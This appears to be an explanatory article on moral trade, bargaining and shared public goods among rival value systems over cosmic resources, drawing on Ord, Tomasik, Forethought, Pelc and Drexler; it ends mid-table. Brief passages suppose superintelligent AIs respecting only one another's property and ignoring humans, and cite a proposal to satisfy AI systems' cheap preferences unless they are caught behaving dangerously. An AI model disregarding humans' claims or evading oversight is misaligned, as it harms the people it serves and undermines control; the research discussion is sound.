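# Moral Trade and Compromise over the Long-Term Future

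## Why rival value systems might share the future

Moral trade is an exchange after which each party thinks that the world is better or that its own moral duties are better met. Philosophers, bargaining theorists and essayists on the far future have asked whether groups with opposed ideals could make such exchanges over the use of the solar system, the galaxy and any reachable space beyond it. The alternative is a contest that one group wins and the others lose.

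A value system is a set of goals and moral views that a person, group or machine acts on. Utilitarians who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, environmentalists who want people to leave wild places alone, and a man who wants only a long and comfortable life all have value systems. The definition includes machines because an artificial intelligence might one day control resources and use them to pursue its own goals.

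### How much there is to share

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so most of the galaxies astronomers can see are already beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth. Cosmic resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that a light signal sent today could eventually reach anywhere within about 16.5 billion light years, a sphere containing some 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If ten billion people split even the lower star count equally, each would have 100 billion stars. Craft that never exceed a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter, which would leave each person about 100 million stars.

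Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts of power. The Sun gives off some thirty trillion times as much, and Ord estimates that starlight across the whole reachable region of the universe totals 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

Ord also estimates how much would be lost by waiting. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, or one part in five billion of the total, so a delay of 50 million years would lose about 1%. By his reckoning, a year's pause is worthwhile if it improves what people do with each galaxy by one part in five billion. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, and Ord notes that some evidence tells against it. If the model is roughly right, there is plenty of time to negotiate, and any rush will come from rivals who fear losing a race.

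### Why early decisions might last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains how such a race could start soon and have a permanent outcome. Minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to launch small craft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with at least a person's range of abilities, and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival. Whoever held the most power at that moment could claim the most stars. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to attack, the first owners would keep them. That condition is uncertain, because every defensive advantage on Earth, including those of castles and trenches, has been temporary.

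Values, like borders, could be locked in, meaning that once set they could hardly change for a very long time. Until now, rulers have died and their successors have thought differently, but AGI might remove that check. A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the machines that do police and military work, and store copies of it in many places. It could then periodically reload the original to test whether the working version had drifted. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and lock in* that institutions of this kind could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

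No political arrangement has proved permanent so far, which is a fair reason to doubt that one could be. Forethought responds with the analogy of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The analogy shows that instability can end, but whether political instability will end depends on someone being able to fix an AGI's goals exactly and prove that they have not changed, which nobody can yet do. There is a precedent, though, for quick divisions with lasting effects. *Carving up the future* recounts how Spain and Portugal agreed on a line between their claims within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, without maps of what they were dividing. Brazilians speak Portuguese today as a result.

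### Why present agreement may not hold

Moral trade and compromise would not matter much if everyone wanted the same things from the long-term future. Most value systems have room for health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to think that this agreement is shallow.

Hedonists think a person's life goes well only to the extent that their experiences are good, while preference-satisfactionists think it depends on whether they get what they want. Both want to cure diseases, because sick people feel bad and can't do much of what they want. Once diseases are gone and both sides can design minds as they like, they no longer have such goals in common. The hedonist's ideal life tends toward uniform bliss with hardly any wishes, while the preference-satisfactionist's might fulfil every wish but contain little pleasure. Forethought's *No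 Easy Eutopia* also considers people who think knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves. They could see a future full of blissful machines as the loss of almost everything that matters.

Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, compared rival moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can board any train because the lines run together. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Ordinary moral life is like the shared stretch, so two people can agree about theft and charity all their lives without finding out that their values diverge in extreme cases. Alexander had begun with a milder comparison from statistics, in which the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip but still has a strong one. He came to doubt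 it because moral extremes differ by more than that. A religious believer would see a universe full of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination rather than a close second to the ideal.

Some of today's agreement also exists because groups that disagree face pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups living in separate galaxies would face less of that pressure. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

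The walking image assumes that reflection has no common destination, so people's values move further apart the longer they reflect. Some evidence suggests that values would converge instead. The World Values Survey finds industrialising societies moving in the same direction, toward more secular values, and a good deal of moral disagreement is really about facts. Two people may differ over legal euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and very capable AI advisers might settle that. Forethought grants the point about facts but replies that an industrial economy may itself have driven the shift in values, so the shift might not continue in an economy without human labour. Even if objective moral truths exist, people could learn them and not care. Without such truths, there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same values. Even two utilitarians who agree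 on maximising happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Nobody has watched a society reflect for thousands of years, so the forecast of divergence is a judgement, but it is plausible enough to make the terms of a settlement worth working out.

### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose chief concern is reducing suffering, imagines two groups racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the pain in them. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner will take everything.

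Each side's outcomes range in value from 0, for losing, to 100, for winning outright. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Each side has a 50% chance of winning the race, so its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. These two expected values are the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement.

The welfarists offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals do not depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. The welfarists would get roughly 60% of what they wanted. The ecologists might also rate the result at about 60 if they care more about diversity and majestic animals than about the number of termites. Each side would then have a certain 60 instead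 of an even chance of 100 or nothing. Such a deal would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and none worse off.

The scores can be read as gambles, which is how Forethought measures value. An outcome scores 60 for the ecologists if they are indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 60% chance of total victory. But Tomasik invented the numbers, and some ecologists would score the offer lower. He mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who was glad to know that his woods had predators even when he did not see them, and who would have been less satisfied with robots. An ecologist like that might score the offer below 50 and prefer to race.

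### The curve of possible compromises

Tomasik draws the best available deals as a curve, with one side's score on each axis. For illustration he uses a formula:

ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)² ÷ 100

Racing produces a straight line, because every point that one side gains in its chance of winning comes off the other's.

| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score from the best deal | Ecologists' score from racing |
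|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 99 | 90 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 62 | about 62 | 38 |
| 90 | 19 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The curve bows outward because each side can concede the things it values least first. When the welfarists go from 0 to 10, the ecologists lose only one point, for the loss of some insects. When the welfarists go from 90 to 100, the ecologists lose 19, because by then they are giving up elephants. From a disagreement point of 50 and 50, any deal on the curve that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71 leaves both sides better off than racing. It is harder to say where in that range they would settle. Unequal odds move the starting point, so a side with a 20% chance of winning gains from any offer above 20.

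Some rival value systems gain nothing by dividing resources instead of gambling for all of them. Tomasik gives the example of a machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, each valuing a doubled output exactly twice as much. Resources used for paperclips can't be used for staples, so the curve of possible outcomes becomes a straight line, and either machine values a guaranteed third of the resources the same as a one-in-three chance of getting them all.

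### How value grows with resources

The gain from sharing also depends on how much a side values each additional portion of resources. Returns may diminish. If value rises with the square root of resources, half of everything is worth 71% of the whole, so a sure half is better than an even chance of getting everything. If value is proportional to resources, half is worth 50%, the same as the even chance. Returns may also increase. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For that agent, half the matter within reach is worth only 25% of the whole, so fighting for all of it at even odds is better than an equal split. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

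Satiable values can be almost fully satisfied with limited resources, so people who hold them lose little by sharing. Resource-hungry values are harder to accommodate because, for people who hold them, doubling their resources is about twice as good or better, however much they already have. Forethought points out that if value is proportional to resources, an ideal society that fills the Milky Way and nothing else achieves one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

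### The main positions

Supporters of moral trade think that rival groups can all gain when each concedes what matters less to it. Others expect abundance to resolve most conflicts, since cosmic resources could meet every value that can be fully satisfied many times over. The engineer Eric Drexler coined the word paretotopia for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. Advocates of a meta-utopia want a common framework within which many communities each pursue their own ideal. *Stratified Utopia* describes a related future, with different values in different layers of the cosmos, and puts the chance of something like it at about 5%. Tomasik argues that each group's share must reflect its power, because a group that expects to win will not accept less than fighting would bring it. Defenders of fair shares answer that groups could agree on a division before any of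 them knows who will hold power. Some people refuse to bargain over certain things because they think doing so would be wrong. *On owning galaxies* questions whether humans would be included in any agreement, since superintelligent AIs, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might respect one another's property and ignore everyone else's.

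## The case for trade between moral views

Two friends can make the same kind of exchange as Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul, who gives 10% of his income to charities that work in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat mainly because it is convenient. He agrees to become a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

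Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not give 1% of her income for their sake alone. But the arrangement roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, so she considers the money well spent. In return for a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the cause he cares about.

Two people can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports the bill. The two gifts would roughly cancel out. Both of them like Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead. The trade can be worthwhile to both even if they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then value the two original gifts together as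 much as a single $500 gift to her side, so she should accept the trade if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights. The same reasoning applies to Christopher.

Sometimes every joint plan leaves one person worse off than they would be without an agreement. In Ord's example, two people spend a Sunday afternoon on separate good causes. They would get more done together, but each thinks so much less of the other's cause that joining it would be slightly worse than working alone. If the situation repeats every week, they can take turns. Otherwise, they can flip a coin and both work on the winner's cause, because an even chance of having both people work on one's own cause may be better than the certainty of working alone. One of them could also join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity of their choice.

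### What counts as a moral trade

Ord defines a moral trade as a trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, both may think the swap makes the world better, but Ord counts it as ordinary trade because it depends on their different needs rather than different moral views. He does include what he calls mixed cases, in which one side gains only money or convenience, such as when someone who objects to eating meat pays a stranger to stop eating it.

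In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a 2025 draft, the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues that the parties to a moral trade must care about each other's beliefs and conduct. A Jewish and a Christian colleague might swap shifts so that both can keep their holy days. Ord's definition would seem to include this swap, since moral differences make it possible, but Pelc calls it ordinary trade because neither colleague wants to change how the other worships. In ordinary trade, someone who likes blueberries is better off among people who prefer raspberries, because they can swap, whereas moral traders would rather everyone already agreed with them.

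Charities and governments already make moral trades. In 1987 Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. Norway supports the Amazon Fund, which compensates Brazilian farmers for leaving the forest standing.

People have more to trade when they care about separate issues. Pelc imagines a population in which each person cares about a different issue and is indifferent to all the others. He argues that if trade were frictionless, these people would be as well off as a population that agreed on a single issue, because each could win everyone else's cooperation by conceding on issues they didn't care about. Political polarisation removes such opportunities. When views on religion, climate and vaccines all line up with party loyalty, opponents find it harder to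 find an issue where one of them can give way without losing much.

### Trust and baselines

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and he can't see her bank account. Friends may simply trust each other. Strangers could show receipts once a year and end the deal if anyone has cheated, which gives both a reason to keep their word. They could also put money in escrow with a third party, and anyone who cheated would lose it. A large enough deposit deters cheating even if the other side probably wouldn't notice it.

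A person's moral theory also affects how far others can trust them. Under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, Victoria should stop paying if the money could do more good elsewhere, as long as nobody could enforce the deal and her reputation would not suffer. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise is wrong in itself is a safer trading partner.

Baselines, meaning what people would have done without the deal, are harder to verify. Victoria gains only if Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he would have. Contracts and deposits don't help with this, and baselines get harder to estimate the longer a deal runs. Ord therefore expects the problem to be smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character.

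Payment can also create bad incentives. A man who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy a good part of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that it could make trade harmful overall, since people would stop making offers they believed made things worse. This argument applies less well to third parties, and Ord grants that a trade can make the world worse by the values of people who had no part in it. He thinks such losses are unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views take part.

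### Swapped votes and cancelled donations

The best-known real cases involve votes. In the 2000 US presidential election, some supporters of the Democrat, Al Gore, lived in states where the result was already certain. Some supporters of Ralph Nader, a minor candidate, lived in contested states and preferred Gore to the Republican, George W. Bush. A Gore supporter in a safe state could agree to vote for Nader if a Nader supporter in a contested state voted for Gore. This gave Gore a vote where it might change the outcome, without reducing Nader's national total. That total mattered to Nader because 5% of the national vote would qualify him for federal funding at the next election.

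In 2000 and 2004, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let thousands of people post offers to swap votes and find partners. Several sites closed because their owners feared prosecution. In 2007, a federal appeals court ruled in Porter v. Bowen that the First Amendment protects honest vote swaps in which no money changes hands.

Donations proved harder to swap. In 2012 Eric Zolt, a law professor, set up Repledge, a website where Democrats and Republicans would pledge money to their parties and name an alternative charity. Equal amounts pledged to each party would go to the charities instead, and any surplus would go to the party that had been pledged more. No trades took place, and accounts differ on why. According to Ord, the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 over the legal questions and could give no clear advice. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the plan,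 but Zolt lacked the roughly $2 million he estimated he needed to run it.

### Whether people would accept such deals

Pelc models a swap of this kind. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to public parks. The Democrat's score is:

γ × (Democrat's gift to own party) − γ × (Republican's gift to own party) + α × (total given to parks)

Here γ is the strength of the Democrat's partisan feeling and α is the value of a dollar for parks. The Republican's score has the same form. Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.2 for both. If both give to their parties, the gifts cancel and each scores 0. If both give to parks, each scores 0.2 × 200 = 40. If the Democrat promises to give to parks but gives to the party, the Democrat scores 100 + 20 = 120 and the Republican who kept the deal scores −80. Both do better if they keep the deal than if they have none, but each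 does better still by cheating while the other keeps it.

Stronger partisanship would raise the reward for cheating and the loss from trusting a cheater, but it would not change the 40 points that each side gets from an honest deal. Strong partisans therefore have more reason to demand guarantees.

Pelc then asked Americans whether they would accept deals like this with imaginary money. In a survey of 2,244 people, 86.2% of those who considered a party donation agreed to redirect $100 to a charity if a supporter of the other party did the same. On abortion, 73% agreed to the equivalent deal. A second survey covered 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 83% of them agreed, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones. Whether the other donor was a moderate or a committed opponent made almost no difference.

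When Pelc asked for people's main reservation about trading in the first survey, a quarter chose distrust of the other person, and about 16% said that people should not make deals over political or moral beliefs. Another 38% had none of the listed reservations. Some respondents had first read a short description of how members of Congress trade votes. Pelc expected this to make the idea seem normal, but it made them less willing to trade.

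The surveys probably overstate how many people would go through with a deal, because participants were only agreeing to redirect imaginary money. Strong partisans, who are the most likely to donate in real life, were also less willing to agree.

### Trading galaxies

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill extend moral trade to cosmic resources in the same Forethought essay in which they doubt whether people's values will converge. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, a society with the comforts and freedoms people already wish for, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia while the total utilitarians filled the other galaxies with happy lives. The majority's values are satiable, so one galaxy is plenty for them, and the total utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours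 podcast, MacAskill said that both groups might get 99.99% of what they would have got with complete control.

Groups with different moral views can trade because they want different things from resources. Some people care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies. Some want benefits soon, for people now alive, and others don't mind waiting. Groups also differ in how much risk they will accept. It may be impossible to tell in advance whether aliens already occupy a distant galaxy, so a cautious group could trade its claim there for something certain nearby.

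Moorhouse and MacAskill emphasize trade because they think few possible futures are near-best, which MacAskill defines as at least 90% as good as the best achievable. Ending poverty and disease would not be enough, and they doubt that nearly everyone will find the right moral view and act on it. They think it more realistic that a minority will, possibly one as small as one person in a million. That minority could then trade with everyone else. For example, most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds, but if treating those minds well cost little, the few who did care could pay the others to do it.

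These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to 5–10%. Both numbers are judgements, and the higher one depends on the right conditions. If a handful of people hold all the power, they probably won't include anyone with the right moral view. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, and some groups might use threats, which MacAskill calls his biggest worry.

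### Hybrid goods and their limit

The Milky Way deal depends on one side having satiable values. MacAskill expects many people to have resource-hungry values, and two groups like that can make few concessions to each other without giving up much of what they value. They could still look for a hybrid good, a use of resources that both value systems rate highly. For example, hedonists and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could together create a society of beings who are very blissful and very wise.

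Two groups with different moral views gain little by agreeing to produce a hybrid good that serves both ideals. Suppose each group controls one galaxy, sees no value in the other's, and scores 1 for a galaxy devoted entirely to its own ideal. Without trade, each group scores 1. If they fill both galaxies with a hybrid good that achieves a fraction *h* of each group's ideal, each scores 2*h*. Trade helps only if *h* is more than one half, and even a perfect hybrid only doubles each group's score.

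MacAskill doubts that most hybrids would give each side more than half the value of its ideal. Two kinds of utilitarian who favour different experiences might each think the other's favourite a tenth as valuable as their own, or worthless. He suspects that the very best experiences are far better than the nearly best, so a life designed for both groups would be a poor substitute for either ideal. Similar values can even make a deal harder. Two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may gain less from trading with each other than with an environmentalist.

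Larger gains require more parties. With 100 equal groups, a hybrid good could in theory multiply each group's score by nearly 100, but only if it were close to ideal for all 100 value systems. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026), by MacAskill and two colleagues, argues that in most cases no such hybrid would exist, and proposes another way for many groups to gain.

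### Moral public goods

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as the relief of poverty in distant countries. Forethought notes that Milton Friedman described the difficulty of funding such goods in 1962. He disliked seeing poverty, so he would benefit from its relief no matter who paid. People might therefore all be willing to give, but only if they were assured that everyone else would.

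Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with a shared good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and cares nothing for other people's simulations. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations of themselves. If they all agree to fill their galaxies with the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much, an outcome each person values 1,000 times more.

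The essay also gives a more detailed example, with $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person's score is:

√(spending on basics) + 0.025 × (spending on self-simulations) + 5 × 10⁻¹² × (everyone's spending on the shared good)

Each extra dollar spent on basics such as food and shelter adds less than the one before. After $400 of basics, another dollar adds less than the 0.025 points it would add if spent on self-simulations. The shared good adds so little per dollar that nobody buys it alone. But if all 10 billion people match each other's spending, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good. That adds 0.05 points, twice as much as a dollar spent on self-simulations, so the shared good becomes the better use of money after $100 of basics.

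| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | all the rest | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

By this formula, acting together nearly doubles each person's score, from 260 to 505. The gain is far smaller than in the galaxy example because these people value self-simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so the agreement is worthwhile only if more than 5 billion of them take part. Forethought thinks that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible in reality, and that a few billion is somewhat plausible. If so, spreading power among thousands, millions or even billions of people could be beneficial.

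### Free riders and taxes

Anyone who joins such an agreement has a reason to cheat, a problem economists call free-riding. In the galaxy example, a person who secretly goes back to self-simulations gains 1 point and loses a thousandth of a point, since the other 999,999 galaxies still hold the shared good.

Forethought's researchers at first hoped that voluntary contracts would solve the problem. An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. One person can block a contract that requires everyone's signature, but if it requires only 90%, each person may hope to be among the 10% who benefit without paying. The essay models 1,000 people who value a dollar of the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. Each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001%,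 the chance of success falls to 0.001%, even though each signatory would get $900 worth of benefit for $1.

Advanced technology might make free-riding easier. People who foresaw a contract to fund a shared good could alter their own minds to stop caring about that good, and the organisers would then have no reason to ask them to pay. Social pressure can get people to contribute in communities of hundreds or thousands, but Forethought doubts that it would work among millions.

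Governments deal with free riders by making everyone pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one or a few governments that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. It argues against a future with millions of independent states, or one where the owners of galaxies have no obligations to anyone else. Taxation has drawbacks, because people must pay for things they don't value and a minority's favourite cause may get nothing. It also differs from Ord's kind of trade, which anyone can refuse.

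Forethought suggests that people who accept evidential decision theory could also cooperate with distant agents they can never contact. This theory treats a person's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, so someone who funds the shared good would have reason to expect that vast numbers of similar agents elsewhere are funding it too. This expectation would remove the temptation to free-ride.

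### Where the argument fails

The case for distributing power widely depends on how people value each additional dollar. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they had thought. If people in the future behave the same way, an agreement that makes the shared good cheaper will not lead them to spend more on it, and the distribution of wealth will not affect total spending on it either.

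Spreading power can even reduce spending on shared goods, because a hundred people's private wants use up more resources than one person's. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person values one unit for private use at 1, has no private use for more, and values each unit of the shared good at 0.001. A single ruler would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good, while a hundred people would keep 100 units and spend 900. An agreement to match each other's spending would not help, because it would raise the value of contributing a unit to only 0.1 for each person, which is less than the value of keeping it.

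With milder diminishing returns, such as square-root functions, a large group that coordinates spends the most on shared goods, a single ruler spends less, and a large group that doesn't coordinate spends the least. Coordination never reduced spending on shared goods in the cases Forethought tried.

People must also agree on which good to fund. They have no shared good if their values have nothing in common, and they don't need a deal if their values are identical. When their values partly overlap, smaller groups may prefer their own projects. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a dollar spent on simulations of himself at 1, a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on the good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists makes each dollar worth 10 million to him, while cooperating with all 10 billion people makes it worth only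 1 million, so he chooses the nation. Large groups could also agree on something that others think is worthless or bad, such as leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves or punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

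## Whether abundance removes the conflict

Groups gain most from trade when they want different things. When they want the same land, energy or matter, whatever one side takes the other loses. Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk that even these groups would have little reason to fight if they expected total resources to grow enormously, for example a thousandfold. He expected AI to take over more and more of the research that improves technology, including AI itself, until it could supply almost any service people asked for. He thought growth on that scale could lead to a "paretotopia", a future that is better for nearly everyone.

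A paretotopia can be unequal. In Drexler's version, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people in the world have orbital spacecraft. He wanted policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. He said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd to people who expected such wealth.

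### What a grab is worth

Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 units of resources. If the total grows to 1.5 units and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows to 1,000 units and one party takes 90%, the other is left with 100 units, 200 times what it had.

The grabber's extra gain also looks small if value rises with the logarithm of resources, so that every doubling adds the same amount, say one point. After 50% growth, an equal split gives each party 0.6 points more than it started with, and taking 90% gives the grabber 1.4 points more. After thousandfold growth, the corresponding gains are 10.0 and 10.8 points.

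Drexler adds that greed creates conflict, so a party that tries to take nearly everything may fail. He gives no figures for the risk, but a simple assumption supplies them. Suppose a failed grab leaves the grabber with its original half unit, because the fight costs it all the growth. If *p* is the chance of failure and *G* is the growth factor, the grab is exactly as attractive as an equal split when:

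(1 − *p*) × log(0.9*G*) + *p* × log(0.5) = log(0.5*G*)

This gives *p* = log 1.8 ÷ log(1.8*G*). With 50% growth, a party would accept up to a 59% risk of failure to take 90% instead of half. With thousandfold growth, it would accept only about 8%.

The drop in acceptable risk comes entirely from how much a party loses if it fails. If the loser of the fight still got 10% of the enlarged total, a party would accept a 27% risk of failure however much the total had grown. If failure could leave it with nothing, it would accept no risk at all, because logarithmic utility falls without limit as resources approach zero. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse take a view similar to Drexler's. They think rivals do better to cooperate where cooperation leads to abundance, but warn that shared abundance is not guaranteed.

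### The view from the starting point

On the logarithmic curve, taking 90% of the resources instead of half is worth about 0.8 points more, whether resources grow by half or a thousandfold. Abundance makes this advantage smaller only relative to what the party taking 90% would gain anyway.

In a footnote to his 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that a logarithmic utility curve can misrepresent how much people value gains. On such a curve, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He thinks most people would care far more about doubling their current income than about doubling a windfall that would change their lives either way. On his account, how much a gain matters depends on the person's circumstances when they evaluate it.

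His argument therefore works only if people make a single decision about the whole expansion before it happens. A thousandfold increase is about 17 rounds of 50% growth, and a party that judged each round separately would accept a 59% risk of failure every time. Two parties that had already split the gains and held 500 units each would be as tempted by a grab as they were at the start.

That makes early preparation important, and much of the 2018 talk is about it. Drexler thought policymakers did not yet take such growth seriously enough to discuss it. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to draft agreements in advance, so that governments would have something to adopt when events discredited their existing plans.

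He also admits that wars have causes other than resources, including religion, ethnicity and old grievances. Drexler says good defences could protect a poorer party from a richer one, but he leaves the details to further work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite him for the possibility that scarcity will largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they argue that rapid growth could still start a war because each country would fear that a rival was about to overtake it.

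### Satiable and resource-hungry values

The logarithm is only one possible curve. In the table below, *x* is what a party holds as a multiple of what it started with. As before, a failed grab returns the party to its starting point. The percentages are the highest risk of failure a party would accept to try for 90% instead of settling for half.

| Value of holding *x* | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
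|---|---|---|
| Satiable: 1 − 1/*x* | 47% | 0.04% |
| Logarithmic: log *x* | 59% | 8% |
| Proportional: *x* | 71% | 44% |
| Increasing returns: *x*² | 80% | 69% |

Drexler's conclusion holds best for satiable values. On the first curve, value can never exceed 1, and an equal split of the thousandfold total reaches 0.999, so seizing more would add almost nothing.

By contrast, if a party's values are resource-hungry, with value proportional to resources, 900 units are worth 80% more to it than 500, just as 0.9 is worth 80% more than 0.5. As resources grow, the risk of failure it would accept to grab the larger share falls at first, because it would lose more growth by failing, but never below 44%. If the party would lose everything by failing, the acceptable risk is 44% at any level of growth, so abundance does not reduce the incentive to grab resources.

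Sharing is even worse under increasing returns. Tomasik's agent, who wants the largest possible happy brain, would give up a guaranteed half of all matter for any chance above 25% of getting all of it. Two such agents could still agree to toss a coin for the whole, which both would prefer to dividing it, but the loser would have to accept the result.

Some evidence suggests that human wants are mostly satiable. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites research finding that wealthy countries often already use so many resources that using more adds very little to people's wellbeing. The paper extends the idea to settling space. If someone wants a thing to happen at least once and sends ten expeditions, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, so an eleventh adds almost nothing.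 But this applies only to people who want something to exist somewhere, whereas a total utilitarian wants every additional happy world as much as the first.

People can also want ever more resources for selfish reasons. Forethought's examples are a person who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and one who wants to own galaxies as collector's items.

Most people probably have both logarithmic and proportional values, and the proportional ones may not show until people are rich. Suppose value is ln *x* + 0.01*x*. At the start, a small increase in *x* adds only a hundredth as much value through the proportional part as through the logarithmic part. With 50% growth, this person would accept a 59% risk of failure, the same as someone with purely logarithmic values, so this choice would not tell them apart. With thousandfold growth, this person would accept a 34% risk, and the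 purely logarithmic person 8%.

Forethought expects very rich people to spend nearly everything on whichever of their preferences levels off most slowly as they spend more. That preference might be altruistic, but the giving of today's billionaires is only weak evidence that it will be. Their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

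Satiable value systems need only a small share of resources, and Forethought recommends giving it to them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly suggests that developers grant an AI system's easily satisfied preferences, such as a high score on its tasks, as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously. This would not satisfy a system with more ambitious goals.

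### Near resources and distant ones

*Stratified Utopia* opens with a conflict between its author's own values. The author wants to go to weekend parties and raise children, but also to maximise total wellbeing, which would leave no room for parties. Everyday values, such as wanting to raise children, need only a human-sized amount of resources, mostly near Earth and fairly soon. Expansive values, such as maximising wellbeing, can be satisfied further with more resources, even if those are billions of light years away. The paper suggests that both kinds could be about 99% satisfied if the region around Earth went to everyday values and the distant galaxies to expansive ones.

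The result would be layered around Earth like an onion. On Earth, people would still drive to school and work ordinary jobs, but without factory farming or extreme poverty. In the next layer people would live for centuries, in the one beyond that they would have mechanical bodies, and farther out they would live in virtual worlds. The outermost and largest layers would hold matter arranged to serve some ideal as efficiently as possible, perhaps with nobody there.

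A numerical example shows why both sides might agree. The everyday side scores 100 for all the near resources and 1 for all the distant ones, and the expansive side scores the reverse. If they divide everything equally, each scores 50.5. If each takes the region it prefers, each scores 100. The author argues that markets, negotiation and even war would tend to produce the second division, because each side would pay the most or fight the hardest for what it valued most.

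The forecast depends on four premises.

| Premise | Author's estimate | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% | Humanity may die out first, or conflict may produce what each side hates |
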